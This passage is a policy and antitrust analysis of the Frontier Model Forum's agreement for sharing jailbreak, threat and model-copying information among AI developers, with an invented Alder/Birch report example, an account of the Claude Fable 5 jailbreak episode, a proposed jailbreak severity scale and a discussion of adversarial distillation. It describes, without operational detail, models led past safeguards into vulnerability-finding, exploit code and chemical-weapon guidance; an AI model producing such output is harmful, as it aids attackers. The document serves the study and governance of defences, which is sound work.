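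The wording on safety research is also loose because it includes enabling "independent capability and safety evaluations", which could mean giving material to outside researchers. None of the other uses suggests passing information to anyone outside the recipient company. If a member received information about a flaw that also affected SpaceXAI's Grok, or free software that thousands of developers use, the published terms wouldn't clearly allow it to warn SpaceXAI or those developers. The sender could presumably give permission, but the Forum doesn't describe a procedure.

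The list of covered uses also doesn't clearly cover some of the Forum's own work. The Frontier Model Forum reports using the agreement to develop practice documents and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The list includes informing "internal policies", but a document written for several companies isn't internal to any of them. It could count as safety research or as part of model evaluation. Still, a shared document on how models should answer a type of request is closer to an agreement about products than a warning is, so members should remain free to depart from it.

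### Sorting one report: an illustration

In this invented example, a member firm called Alder finds that a way of disguising harmful requests defeats the safeguards on its own model. It tries the same method on the public model of another member, Birch, and succeeds. An engineer at Alder drafts a report to Birch, and a lawyer reviews it before Alder sends it.

The lawyer has three options for each item. "Share" means sending it, "strip" means sending it without the sensitive part, and "refuse" means withholding it, even if Birch asks for it.

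| Item in the draft | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Share | Birch can't find the fault without it, and it reveals nothing about either company's business |
| Affected version of Birch's model | Share | Birch has to know which public product to repair |
| Success rate of 62 in 100 attempts on that model | Share | It shows how urgent the repair is, and anyone with an account could measure it |
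| Test prompts | Share with a small, named security team | Birch needs them to reproduce the flaw and check its repair, but a leak would help attackers |
| Name of the customer who first noticed the flaw | Strip | "A customer noticed it" is enough, and the name would tell Birch whom Alder serves |
| Query cost: 400 queries per attempt, which cost Alder $6 to run | Strip | The number of queries shows how much effort an attack takes, but the $6 reveals Alder's costs |
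| Alder's repair, with its code and effect on running costs | Strip | A general description helps Birch, while the code is Alder's property and the costs could help Birch predict its prices |
| Result of the same attack on Alder's unreleased model | Refuse | It discloses a future product and part of its quality, and Birch doesn't need it |
| Release date of that model | Refuse | It would let Birch time its own launch |
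| Suggestion that both companies hold back new models until they have a repair | Refuse | It proposes an agreement about when to sell |

An engineer might miss the problem with sharing the query cost, for example, because it looks harmless. Suppose Alder's published price for 400 queries is $20. Birch can now work out that Alder keeps $14, or 70%, before its other expenses. Birch would then know roughly how far Alder could cut its price without losing money on each query. Birch can learn everything it needs to know about the attack from the number of queries.

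Whether Alder should share the customer's name depends on who the customer is. If it is a bank that noticed the flaw, the relationship is commercial and the bank should stay anonymous. If the account belonged to the attacker, the name could be threat information that the agreement covers, and Alder might share it after checking what privacy law and its promises to customers allow.

If Alder intends to publish its discovery in 60 days, Birch needs to know the deadline. But if Alder plans to publish it in the safety report that accompanies its next model, the deadline also reveals the model's release date. In that case, Alder should choose a different deadline or publish the discovery separately.

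Felstead explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal statute on joint research, doesn't protect exchanges among competitors about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution unless they are reasonably required for the purpose of the joint work. Whether or not the statute covers the Forum's exchange, the lawyer can use the list as a guide to what to remove. The exception suggests testing each fact by whether Birch would be less able to repair its model without it. By that test, the lawyer would keep the success rate and remove Alder's costs.

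Deleting the last item isn't enough, because in it the engineer proposes an agreement with a competitor. Even if Birch rejected the suggestion and there was no agreement, the written proposal would look terrible for Alder in a case like the September 2026 lawsuit over an alleged slowdown. The lawyer should explain this to the engineer and make sure that nobody raises the idea by telephone instead.

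Finally, Alder has to decide who gets the report. According to the transcript Hendrix published, Meserole told Congress that the Forum maintains a "multilateral" mechanism, but it isn't clear whether a sender can choose which members receive a report. If all of them receive it, four other competitors learn that Birch's current model has a serious weakness. They need to know the type of flaw, because their models may share it, but not the affected version or the success rate, at least until Birch has fixed the flaw. Alder should therefore send the full report to Birch and a version without Birch's name to the others.

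### Terms the Forum has not described

Felstead noted in November 2025 that very few details of how the sharing works were public, and the May 2026 brief gave only some of the missing details. The Forum refers to "protocols and policies" and to legal and technical infrastructure that supports "secure, confidential exchange", but hasn't published them.

A contract like this would normally contain several further terms that the Forum has not mentioned. The agreement may still include them, but the effects of each one being absent or weak are worth considering because outsiders could observe some of them.

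The first issue is confidentiality, which the Forum at least mentions. A contract would normally specify how long the duty of confidentiality lasts, who counts as an outsider and what happens when a court or regulator demands the information. Without clear rules, a researcher who left a member company for a start-up might treat a colleague's jailbreak collection as ordinary professional knowledge and take it along. A company might also hesitate to send a report because it didn't know whether the recipient would have to disclose it to a government. The Forum itself warns that organisations will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements.

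Screening by counsel is what Alder's lawyer did. Asking lawyers to read every message would slow the exchange down, so a contract might let engineers send routine reports on a fixed form and require a lawyer's review only for messages that contain free text or mention unreleased models or dates. Without any screening, the exchange would work well until someone accidentally included a launch date in a message. Alder couldn't make Birch forget the date, and the public might not learn of the disclosure until a plaintiff obtained the messages years later.

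An access list names the people at each company who may open a report. It should include security engineers and safety researchers and exclude anyone who sets prices or plans products. The Frontier Model Forum says it brings together the teams working directly on technical solutions, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that everyone else is kept out. If the list were missing or badly kept, a competitor's secret weakness might turn up in a sales presentation, or a product manager might ask a question that suggested knowledge of a report.

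Companies also need logs of who sent, opened and copied each item. If a jailbreak appeared on a public website, the members would probably all suspect each other unless logs showed who had downloaded it. In an antitrust case, logs could help the members show that they had exchanged bug reports and not prices. Keeping logs is worthwhile even though plaintiffs could demand them, because a court may trust a complete record more than the members' recollections.

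The agreement needs some kind of audit, because otherwise members have to trust each other to keep to the nine covered uses. The company that generated 20,000 training examples from a competitor's jailbreaks could add them to its general training data, and nobody outside the training team would notice. The sender couldn't detect this by testing the finished model, since a model can improve for many reasons. An outside auditor could at least check that the company stored the shared material separately and recorded how it was used.

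The agreement also needs penalties for breaking it. The members could suspend an offender's access or require it to return the material or pay damages. As with expulsion from the Forum, they should set out the procedure in advance. Without penalties, a wronged company's simplest response would be to quietly stop sharing. The Forum could still truthfully say that all members are party to the agreement, even as the reports became fewer and less informative.

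The voluntary design could also let a company read everything and contribute nothing, since no published term requires members to share information in return. The Frontier Model Forum calls information sharing typically bidirectional and reciprocal, but that describes usual practice, not a commitment. Even a yearly count of each member's reports, shared among the members, would make it harder to receive information without contributing any.

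Publishing the contract would answer many of these questions. The Forum has already published the clauses that define what members may share and use, or at least a close summary of them. The text of a confidentiality clause doesn't help an attacker, so the Forum could also publish the remaining terms, along with a short annual statement from an outside lawyer on whether the members had complied. It would be unwise to publish the technical details of the secure channel, and perhaps the names of the people with access.

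### Two reasons for a narrow agreement

The Forum calls the agreement narrow in both the 2025 announcement and the 2026 brief. In the brief, it argues mainly that a narrow scope makes the exchange useful. A well-defined set of risks lets the Forum gather the people who work on them and give them information they can act on. A vague mandate can overwhelm them with reports that lack context, and an important warning can reach nobody because no one is responsible for receiving it. Meserole made the same case to Congress under the heading "signal rather than volume".

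The practical argument is convincing for routine sharing. An engineer who protects a model against biological misuse can use ten good jailbreaks, but may never read a thousand complaints about rude answers. A small, predictable exchange is also easier for a busy company to maintain.

The legal benefit is real, but restricting the subject matter provides only part of it. Every item in Alder's draft concerned a genuine vulnerability, including the three that the lawyer refused to send. Even a message on a proper topic can disclose a release date in a single sentence. Members are protected by the combination of the restricted subject matter, the limits on use and somebody who checks the messages. The Forum has described the first two in some detail but has said very little about the third.

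A narrow agreement is also easier to defend under the rule of reason. If the members exchange little unnecessary information, a plaintiff will find it harder to show that a more limited exchange would have worked as well. And if engineers received the information they needed, the members can cite more reliable models as a benefit to competition.

The members are still unsure of their legal position, despite the agreement's narrow drafting. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance more than a year after they signed it. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about the copying of their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel saw no need for an exemption but still wanted the agencies to give companies some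 reassurance and set limits.

The two reasons for keeping the scope narrow conflict when the information is about unreleased models. If focused information is valuable because recipients can act on it, an early warning about a dangerous new ability is among the most valuable things a member could send. That also makes it commercially valuable, so a cautious lawyer would want to keep it out. The agreement covers capabilities of concern, but the Forum hasn't explained publicly how members handle this conflict. As a compromise, members could send a short message, cleared by lawyers, that omits the model's results. Other developers would get less detail but would still know what to look for in their own models.

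Pressure to widen the agreement will probably grow. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier developers, explore sharing with governments, and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Warnings would be more useful if more organizations received them, but they would also be more likely to leak. Adding companies would expose each developer's weaknesses to more competitors, although it would also weaken the complaint that the largest developers keep safety information to themselves. The Forum could admit new companies without adding new kinds of information, but it should settle the rules on unreleased models before doing either.

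## Running the exchange

The Forum's trial briefings before the agreement covered only what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. They could show whether a warning reached the right researchers at the other companies, but not whether companies would share findings they would rather keep private.

### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum reported that by 16 February 2026 its members had exchanged all three kinds of covered information, including repositories of jailbreaks. A repository is more useful than a single report because a developer can run the full collection against each new version of its model and see which old attacks work again.

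The Frontier Model Forum was developing guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts through the exchange, and hoped to say more about them later in the year. In May it added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them.

Neither the February update nor the May brief gives the number of reports exchanged, response times or an example of a fix. The Forum's statements also don't show whether a few companies sent nearly all of the reports.

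An outsider could judge the exchange from a few figures. The most basic are the number of reports in each category and how many of the six companies sent at least one. The share of jailbreaks that also worked on a recipient's model would be more revealing, because the case for sharing depends on attacks working across models. If members exchanged 200 jailbreaks and only five worked elsewhere, each company could rely mostly on its own testing. The typical times from discovery to report and from report to repair would also be useful, since a warning that takes two months may arrive after attackers have started using the flaw.

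The Forum could publish all of this as totals for the whole group, some months late, much like the statistics that the Supreme Court approved in *Maple Flooring*. Counts for each company would be riskier, because customers might take many reports about one model as proof that it is weak when researchers had only tested it more. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave ask developers to make heavy use of the Forum's exchange and to publish how much they use it. Barton-Cooper works for the research programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, the group behind the security leaderboard.

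### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that people confuse three different activities and so design them badly.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, ideally before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
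| Who informs whom | Developers, researchers and governments inform each other | Usually a developer informs an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Duty | Voluntary | Usually legal | Falls mainly on the affected developer |

Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused. Telling other developers about it is information sharing. If a criminal later uses the jailbreak to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer may have to notify an authority, which is incident reporting. Blocking the method and closing the criminal's account are part of incident response.

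The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants companies to share near misses through voluntary channels, and it doesn't want participation to trigger a legal duty to report.

This argument suits the Forum's members, who would probably prefer fewer legal duties, but experience in other industries supports it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

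### The Claude Fable 5 episode

A month after the Forum published its warning, a report about a jailbreak had far more serious consequences for one of its members, Anthropic, than a fine. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to stop it helping with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon soon got past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

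*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

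This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also reports that Amazon gave officials its findings, and that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, called them too. Anthropic confirms that the government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report. We can therefore safely conclude that Amazon reported the jailbreak to the government, but not that Jassy wanted what followed.

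At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Early that evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

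The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick repair or pause would have prevented the affair. Both sides could be partly right, since the flaw may have been minor and Anthropic may still have handled the government's concerns badly.

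None of these accounts mentions the Forum, and there is no public evidence that its exchange played any part. Amazon's warning to Anthropic could have gone through the exchange, since both companies are members and the 2025 agreement covers this kind of message. But Amazon had other ways to reach Anthropic. It has invested at least $13 billion in the company, sells access to Claude through its cloud business and was among the first companies to receive Mythos in April.

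The episode mixed activities that the Forum wants to keep separate. Amazon's message to Anthropic was information sharing, and it apparently arrived promptly. Jassy's conversation with Bessent worked like an incident report, but no rule defined what was reportable, and the information came from an investor and competitor instead of the developer. The response began with a 90-minute deadline and, according to Anthropic's side, no details of the threat. The Forum had advised against deadlines that leave no time for analysis. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence.

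The penalty fell on Anthropic, whose model had the flaw, rather than Amazon, which reported it. This gives companies a reason to keep quiet about flaws in their own models, but not about flaws in a competitor's. A member that wants to warn the other five about a weakness in its best product now has to consider that one of their chief executives might tell a cabinet secretary about it.

The limits on covered use apply to companies that receive information. They might prevent a recipient from telling the government, because none of the nine published uses clearly includes doing so. Amazon found the flaw itself, so it would probably have been free to tell officials even if it had also warned Anthropic through the Forum.

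Members could address this gap with a rule that whoever finds a flaw in another member's model tells the developer first, allows a short time for a reply unless an attack is under way, and warns the developer before going to the authorities. This would be much better than promising not to tell anyone else, which would close the gap but keep real dangers from the government and look like a cover-up when it came out.

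Outsiders can't tell whether the episode reduced sharing among the members, because the Forum has published no counts from before or after June. Anthropic has become more open with the government. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and it now accepts reports about Fable 5 from any security researcher. But it made these changes under pressure. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to report malicious activity, among other things, and warned that the department could reimpose them, in a letter seen by Reuters. A company may report more to a government that can shut down its products and still volunteer less to its competitors.

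### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how bad the Fable 5 jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic outlined a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that had early access to Mythos. Anthropic then published a fuller draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
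|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up an expert's work |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

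Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, it might give even expert hackers new capabilities but work only after hours of skilled prompting.

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically level 0. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. This rule gives some protection against developers playing down flaws in their own products, although they could still choose low scores at the start.

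Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could, but it would be at level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero or close to it for capability gain. Anthropic drafted the scale while it was arguing that this jailbreak was minor, so it had an interest in comparing models with the tools already available. The comparison is still sensible, because an attacker gains little by jailbreaking one model when another will do the same job without a jailbreak. But as other models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even though it can do as much damage as before. If every company's model helped with a certain kind of attack, each company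 could call a jailbreak of its own model minor.

The rating scheme that the Forum proposed in autumn 2026 has the same four criteria as this draft and almost certainly grew out of it, since Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all members. Ferreira likens the scheme to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Now that the Forum has proposed it, the scale looks less like one company's defence of its own product. The scheme is still a proposal, and it covers cyberattacks but not biological or chemical weapons.

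A common scale also makes it easier to leave commercial information out of a report. Suppose Alder, the invented company from the ten-item draft example, wants Birch to treat a jailbreak as urgent. Without a scale, Alder's engineer might write that the flaw has delayed a launch or that a large customer is threatening to leave. Either remark would get Birch's attention but also give a competitor sensitive information. With a scale, the engineer can send four scores and the evidence for them, and Birch can rank the report against its other fixes. Alder also doesn't need to mention its unreleased models, because the scale measures capability gain against tools already widely available.

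The antitrust risk would come from attaching agreed responses to the levels. Anthropic and its partners also want to set out how developers should respond to jailbreaks, in what Fortune describes as a shared playbook. A rule that members warn affected developers within a day of confirming a level 4 jailbreak would be fairly safe, but a rule that they withdraw any model with such a jailbreak would be an agreement among competitors about what to sell. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. The other members could each make a similar promise about their own conduct without agreeing on anything.

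### Non-members and governments

The Forum apparently hadn't announced any outside participant in its exchange by early December 2026, ten months after it set out plans for a pilot with other frontier developers. It would be safest to start with vulnerabilities in public models, which involve less commercial information than reports on threats or new capabilities. The outside company would have to accept the same limits as the members on using shared information. The members would have to send it reports about their own weaknesses, which may be harder.

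Plans for sharing with governments were just as tentative. In February the Frontier Model Forum aimed to build further secure channels "as needed", and in May it was still exploring the idea. In June Meserole asked policymakers to build on companies' existing channels to the government and to set clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency. Companies would have good reason not to send the government a working jailbreak if a journalist could then request a copy.

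Companies have since expanded their dealings with the government, with no announced role for the Forum. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models, advance copies of its threat reports and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, set up under an executive order of 2 June. In October the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but argues that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

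These promises could conflict with the Forum's agreement. Suppose OpenAI uses the exchange to send Anthropic a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but the published list of covered uses doesn't clearly allow it to pass on what OpenAI sent. If Anthropic reports only the effect on its own model, officials will probably ask whether other models have the same flaw. OpenAI can foresee this and may withhold the jailbreak, which is what the Forum warned about in May.

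The Forum wants its exchange to work alongside incident reporting, so it should settle this case early. It could let each company report flaws in its own models, including flaws it learned of through the exchange, and leave other members to report on theirs. The government would still hear about every affected model if each developer kept its promises.

### Reports from outside researchers

Many jailbreaks come from people outside these companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that such researchers have no dependable way to report what they find. They wrote that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For CBRN risks, both companies ran bounty programmes that required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies graded the findings by criteria researchers couldn't see.

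In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful requests. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

The non-disclosure agreements cause particular trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports it to Anthropic under such an agreement may not be allowed to warn OpenAI. Anthropic could presumably pass the finding on through the Forum's exchange, but the researcher cannot check whether it did. Some researchers avoid the problem by publishing their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them too.

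Google has given the clearest reply. It doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right answer for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies instead on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found no way to describe a method of attack, only to report a single bad response. Google's argument is weak even if repairs are slow, because a company that needs a long time to fix a flaw has more reason to hear about it early.

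Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closer to what researchers want. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. The Forum's rating scheme partly addresses the complaint about secret grading, but it also covers only cyberattacks.

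Barton-Cooper and Gleave ultimately want an independent clearinghouse that would take in jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and let the researcher publish after a set time. Their model is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of ordinary software flaws since 1988. Researchers at six American universities took a first step in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

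An independent clearinghouse would also carry less antitrust risk than direct exchange, because competitors would receive technical findings from a neutral body rather than from each other. Setting it up properly would take years. In the meantime, the Forum could open an address for reporting jailbreaks that affect more than one member's models and tell each researcher which companies had received their report.

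## Sharing information about model copying

A lawyer can usually remove the business details from a jailbreak report and leave something useful. This is much harder with reports of adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, without permission, to copy its abilities. Those who do this are often both customers and competitors of the developer, and stopping them protects the developer's sales as well as public safety.

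Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some open models have licences that allow it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), adversarial distillation often breaks the developer's terms of use.

### Safety and sales

The Forum argues that copying is a safety risk because the copy gains the original model's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. In his written testimony, Meserole warns that foreign competitors could advance faster, and that hackers linked to their governments could then use the results against the United States. If the copy is openly released, criminals everywhere can use it too.

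Missing safeguards are only part of the problem. Just Security points out that anyone can cheaply train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. This is equally true of open-weight models developed without copying. The main added risk from distillation is that dangerous abilities become freely available sooner.

A few months could still matter a great deal. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, testified at the same hearing in June 2026 that only 6% of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos had been fixed, according to the transcript Hendrix published. Every month before attackers get a similar model gives defenders time to fix more of the rest.

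The commercial argument is that a developer could pay for research and then lose customers and profit to a product built partly from it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) calls this a significant business risk because many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones.

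The Forum's brief doesn't mention lost sales, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes distillation without permission as a form of intellectual property theft that typically poses no risk to average users. The risk falls mainly on developers, though Google also mentions that someone might copy a coding model to use it without safeguards.

Both motives can be sincere, but a court would treat them differently. Exchanging warnings about attacks improves the security of the companies' products, while working together to keep a cheaper competitor out of the market is what antitrust law exists to prevent.

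### From disclosure to cautious discussion

Google published its findings on 12 February 2026. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts and said the copying attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world.

OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China the same day. In it, the company accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Seetharaman and Arámburo report that OpenAI had also seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions.

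Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. On 23 February, it reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
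| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. But DeepSeek has reported using only about 800,000 examples in one stage of training its R1 model, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could still be a useful addition to a similar dataset.

The figures are Anthropic's own. Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of the attributions because they had seen the same actors on their platforms. It was already sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

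The Forum published its brief on the same day as Anthropic's figures. The brief explains the problem in general terms and accuses no company.

On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, although FDD describes it as an announcement by the companies. Chinese state media called the report evidence of American "anxiety" about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

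Two months later, Meserole gave Congress a more modest account. His best-known remarks on the subject came in answer to Representative Vince Fong, according to Hendrix's transcript. After mentioning the Forum's "fairly conservative approach" to discussing detection, he added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The transcript may contain small errors, but he repeated the point later when the subcommittee's chairman asked about antitrust law. His written testimony only asks, in a footnote, for more clarity about distillation.

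Just Security went further in August, writing that US companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation. This conflicts with Bloomberg's report and Anthropic's account if it means that the companies share nothing, but it is easier to reconcile with both if "stop" refers to countermeasures. The companies were exchanging some information that helps them detect copying, but as of June they had not discussed within the Forum what to do about it. Meserole was speaking only for the Forum, so two companies might have discussed countermeasures privately. Members may also have gone further since June.

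A company acting alone can also help the others. In January, Google disrupted IPIDEA, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Sandra Joyce of Google told the hearing that more than 500 threat actors had been using it for purposes including distillation.

### Four possible responses

The difference between detecting and countering model copying matters legally because companies can share what they know and still decide for themselves how to respond. This table applies the usual antitrust theories to four possible responses and compares each response with the published terms of the 2025 agreement.

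| Response | Antitrust theory | Published categories | Published uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical indicators | Information exchange, under the rule of reason | Mostly covered, as threats | Covered for detection and monitoring |
| Naming a suspected customer | Information exchange, and possible evidence of a boycott | Probably covered if there is evidence of an attack | Covered for profiles of attackers |
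| Jointly refusing to serve the customer | Group boycott, possibly illegal per se | Not covered | Not covered |
| Agreeing to restrict access to new models | Restraint on output, possibly illegal per se | Not covered | Not covered |

### Sharing technical indicators

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies could usefully share information such as account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other what a customer wrote.

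Companies can share all of this without revealing a price or a launch date, and they have a strong security reason to do so. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) warned that Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider can detect the whole operation.

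A report about model copying can still reveal commercial information. Suppose Alder, the invented company that sent Birch a jailbreak report, tells Birch that a suspicious reseller made 5 million requests last month, and that this was 4% of Alder's traffic. Birch can work out that Alder handled about 125 million requests that month. Birch needed only the reseller's network addresses to search its own records.

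Fraudulent accounts fit the agreement's definition of a threat well, because they involve unauthorised access. A customer who signs up under its real name, pays its bills and then trains its own model on the answers is a harder case. It has broken its contract, but it had permission to use the member's model, and Google's definition of these attacks refers to "legitimate access". If members want the agreement to cover such customers, they should add distillation to the definition.

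The permitted uses are less of a problem because they include monitoring for security purposes. Protecting a model from copying is a security purpose in the ordinary sense, even if it also protects revenue.

The Forum's small membership may limit the benefit of information sharing more than antitrust law does. The federal agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies have copied from, but its developer, SpaceXAI, isn't a member. A company that the six member firms had blocked could still copy from Grok.

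### Naming a suspected customer

A customer's name is more sensitive than a network address because it reveals the buyer to a competitor. But the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to exchange information about particular customers to prevent fraud.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), manufacturers had promised builders cement for specific jobs at a fixed price. When the market price rose, some builders ordered the full amount for one job from several manufacturers and used the extra cement elsewhere. The manufacturers therefore told each other about these contracts and checked how much cement each job needed. They also exchanged lists of customers who were late in paying. The Court found no violation, noting that the government had not shown any agreement about how the manufacturers would use the lists or which customers would get credit.

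In *Container*, the Court distinguished the cement case because those manufacturers were protecting themselves from fraud. A member that tells the others about a customer using hundreds of false accounts can make a similar argument. The argument is weaker if the member names a customer merely for buying a lot and developing a competing model.

Mistakes are also likely because, as the Forum acknowledges, the behaviour it associates with copying can have harmless explanations. Anthropic found resellers that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and one of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A software company in Singapore might buy access through such a reseller without knowing about the distillation. If Alder circulates the company's name, five competitors may start to treat the company as if it had copied a model.

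The federal agencies have publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of model copying. A member that traces an account to one of these companies can close it on the basis of the government's warning, without a competitor's tip. But copiers hide behind intermediaries, so the names most useful to members usually aren't public.

The 2025 agreement probably covers naming a suspected attacker, since members are allowed to build profiles of attackers. However, the recipient's sales team is not allowed to use the name.

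### Refusing to serve the customer together

The companies could go further and agree not to serve suspected copiers. Published discussion of distillation has focused on sharing information and timing releases, so what follows is an inference from older boycott cases.

The closest precedent also involved copying. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), dress designers and manufacturers objected to competitors who copied their designs and sold the copies for less. The guild's members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked the copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, many of them under pressure. The Supreme Court upheld an order to end the boycott. It held that the boycott would not have been justified even if copying the dresses had been unlawful.

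AI companies would have a better case in some respects. Copying a dress required no fraud, whereas Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts. Under *Northwest*, the per se rule also no longer covers every joint refusal to deal. But the member firms have a large share of the market, and the suspects compete with them. The federal agencies also say distillation forms the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, which a plaintiff could quote as evidence that the boycott had cut it off from something it needed to compete.

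A Chinese lab that had lied about its identity would still be an unattractive plaintiff. The Singapore company would be a much better plaintiff, since it did nothing wrong and could lose access to most of the best American models in a day.

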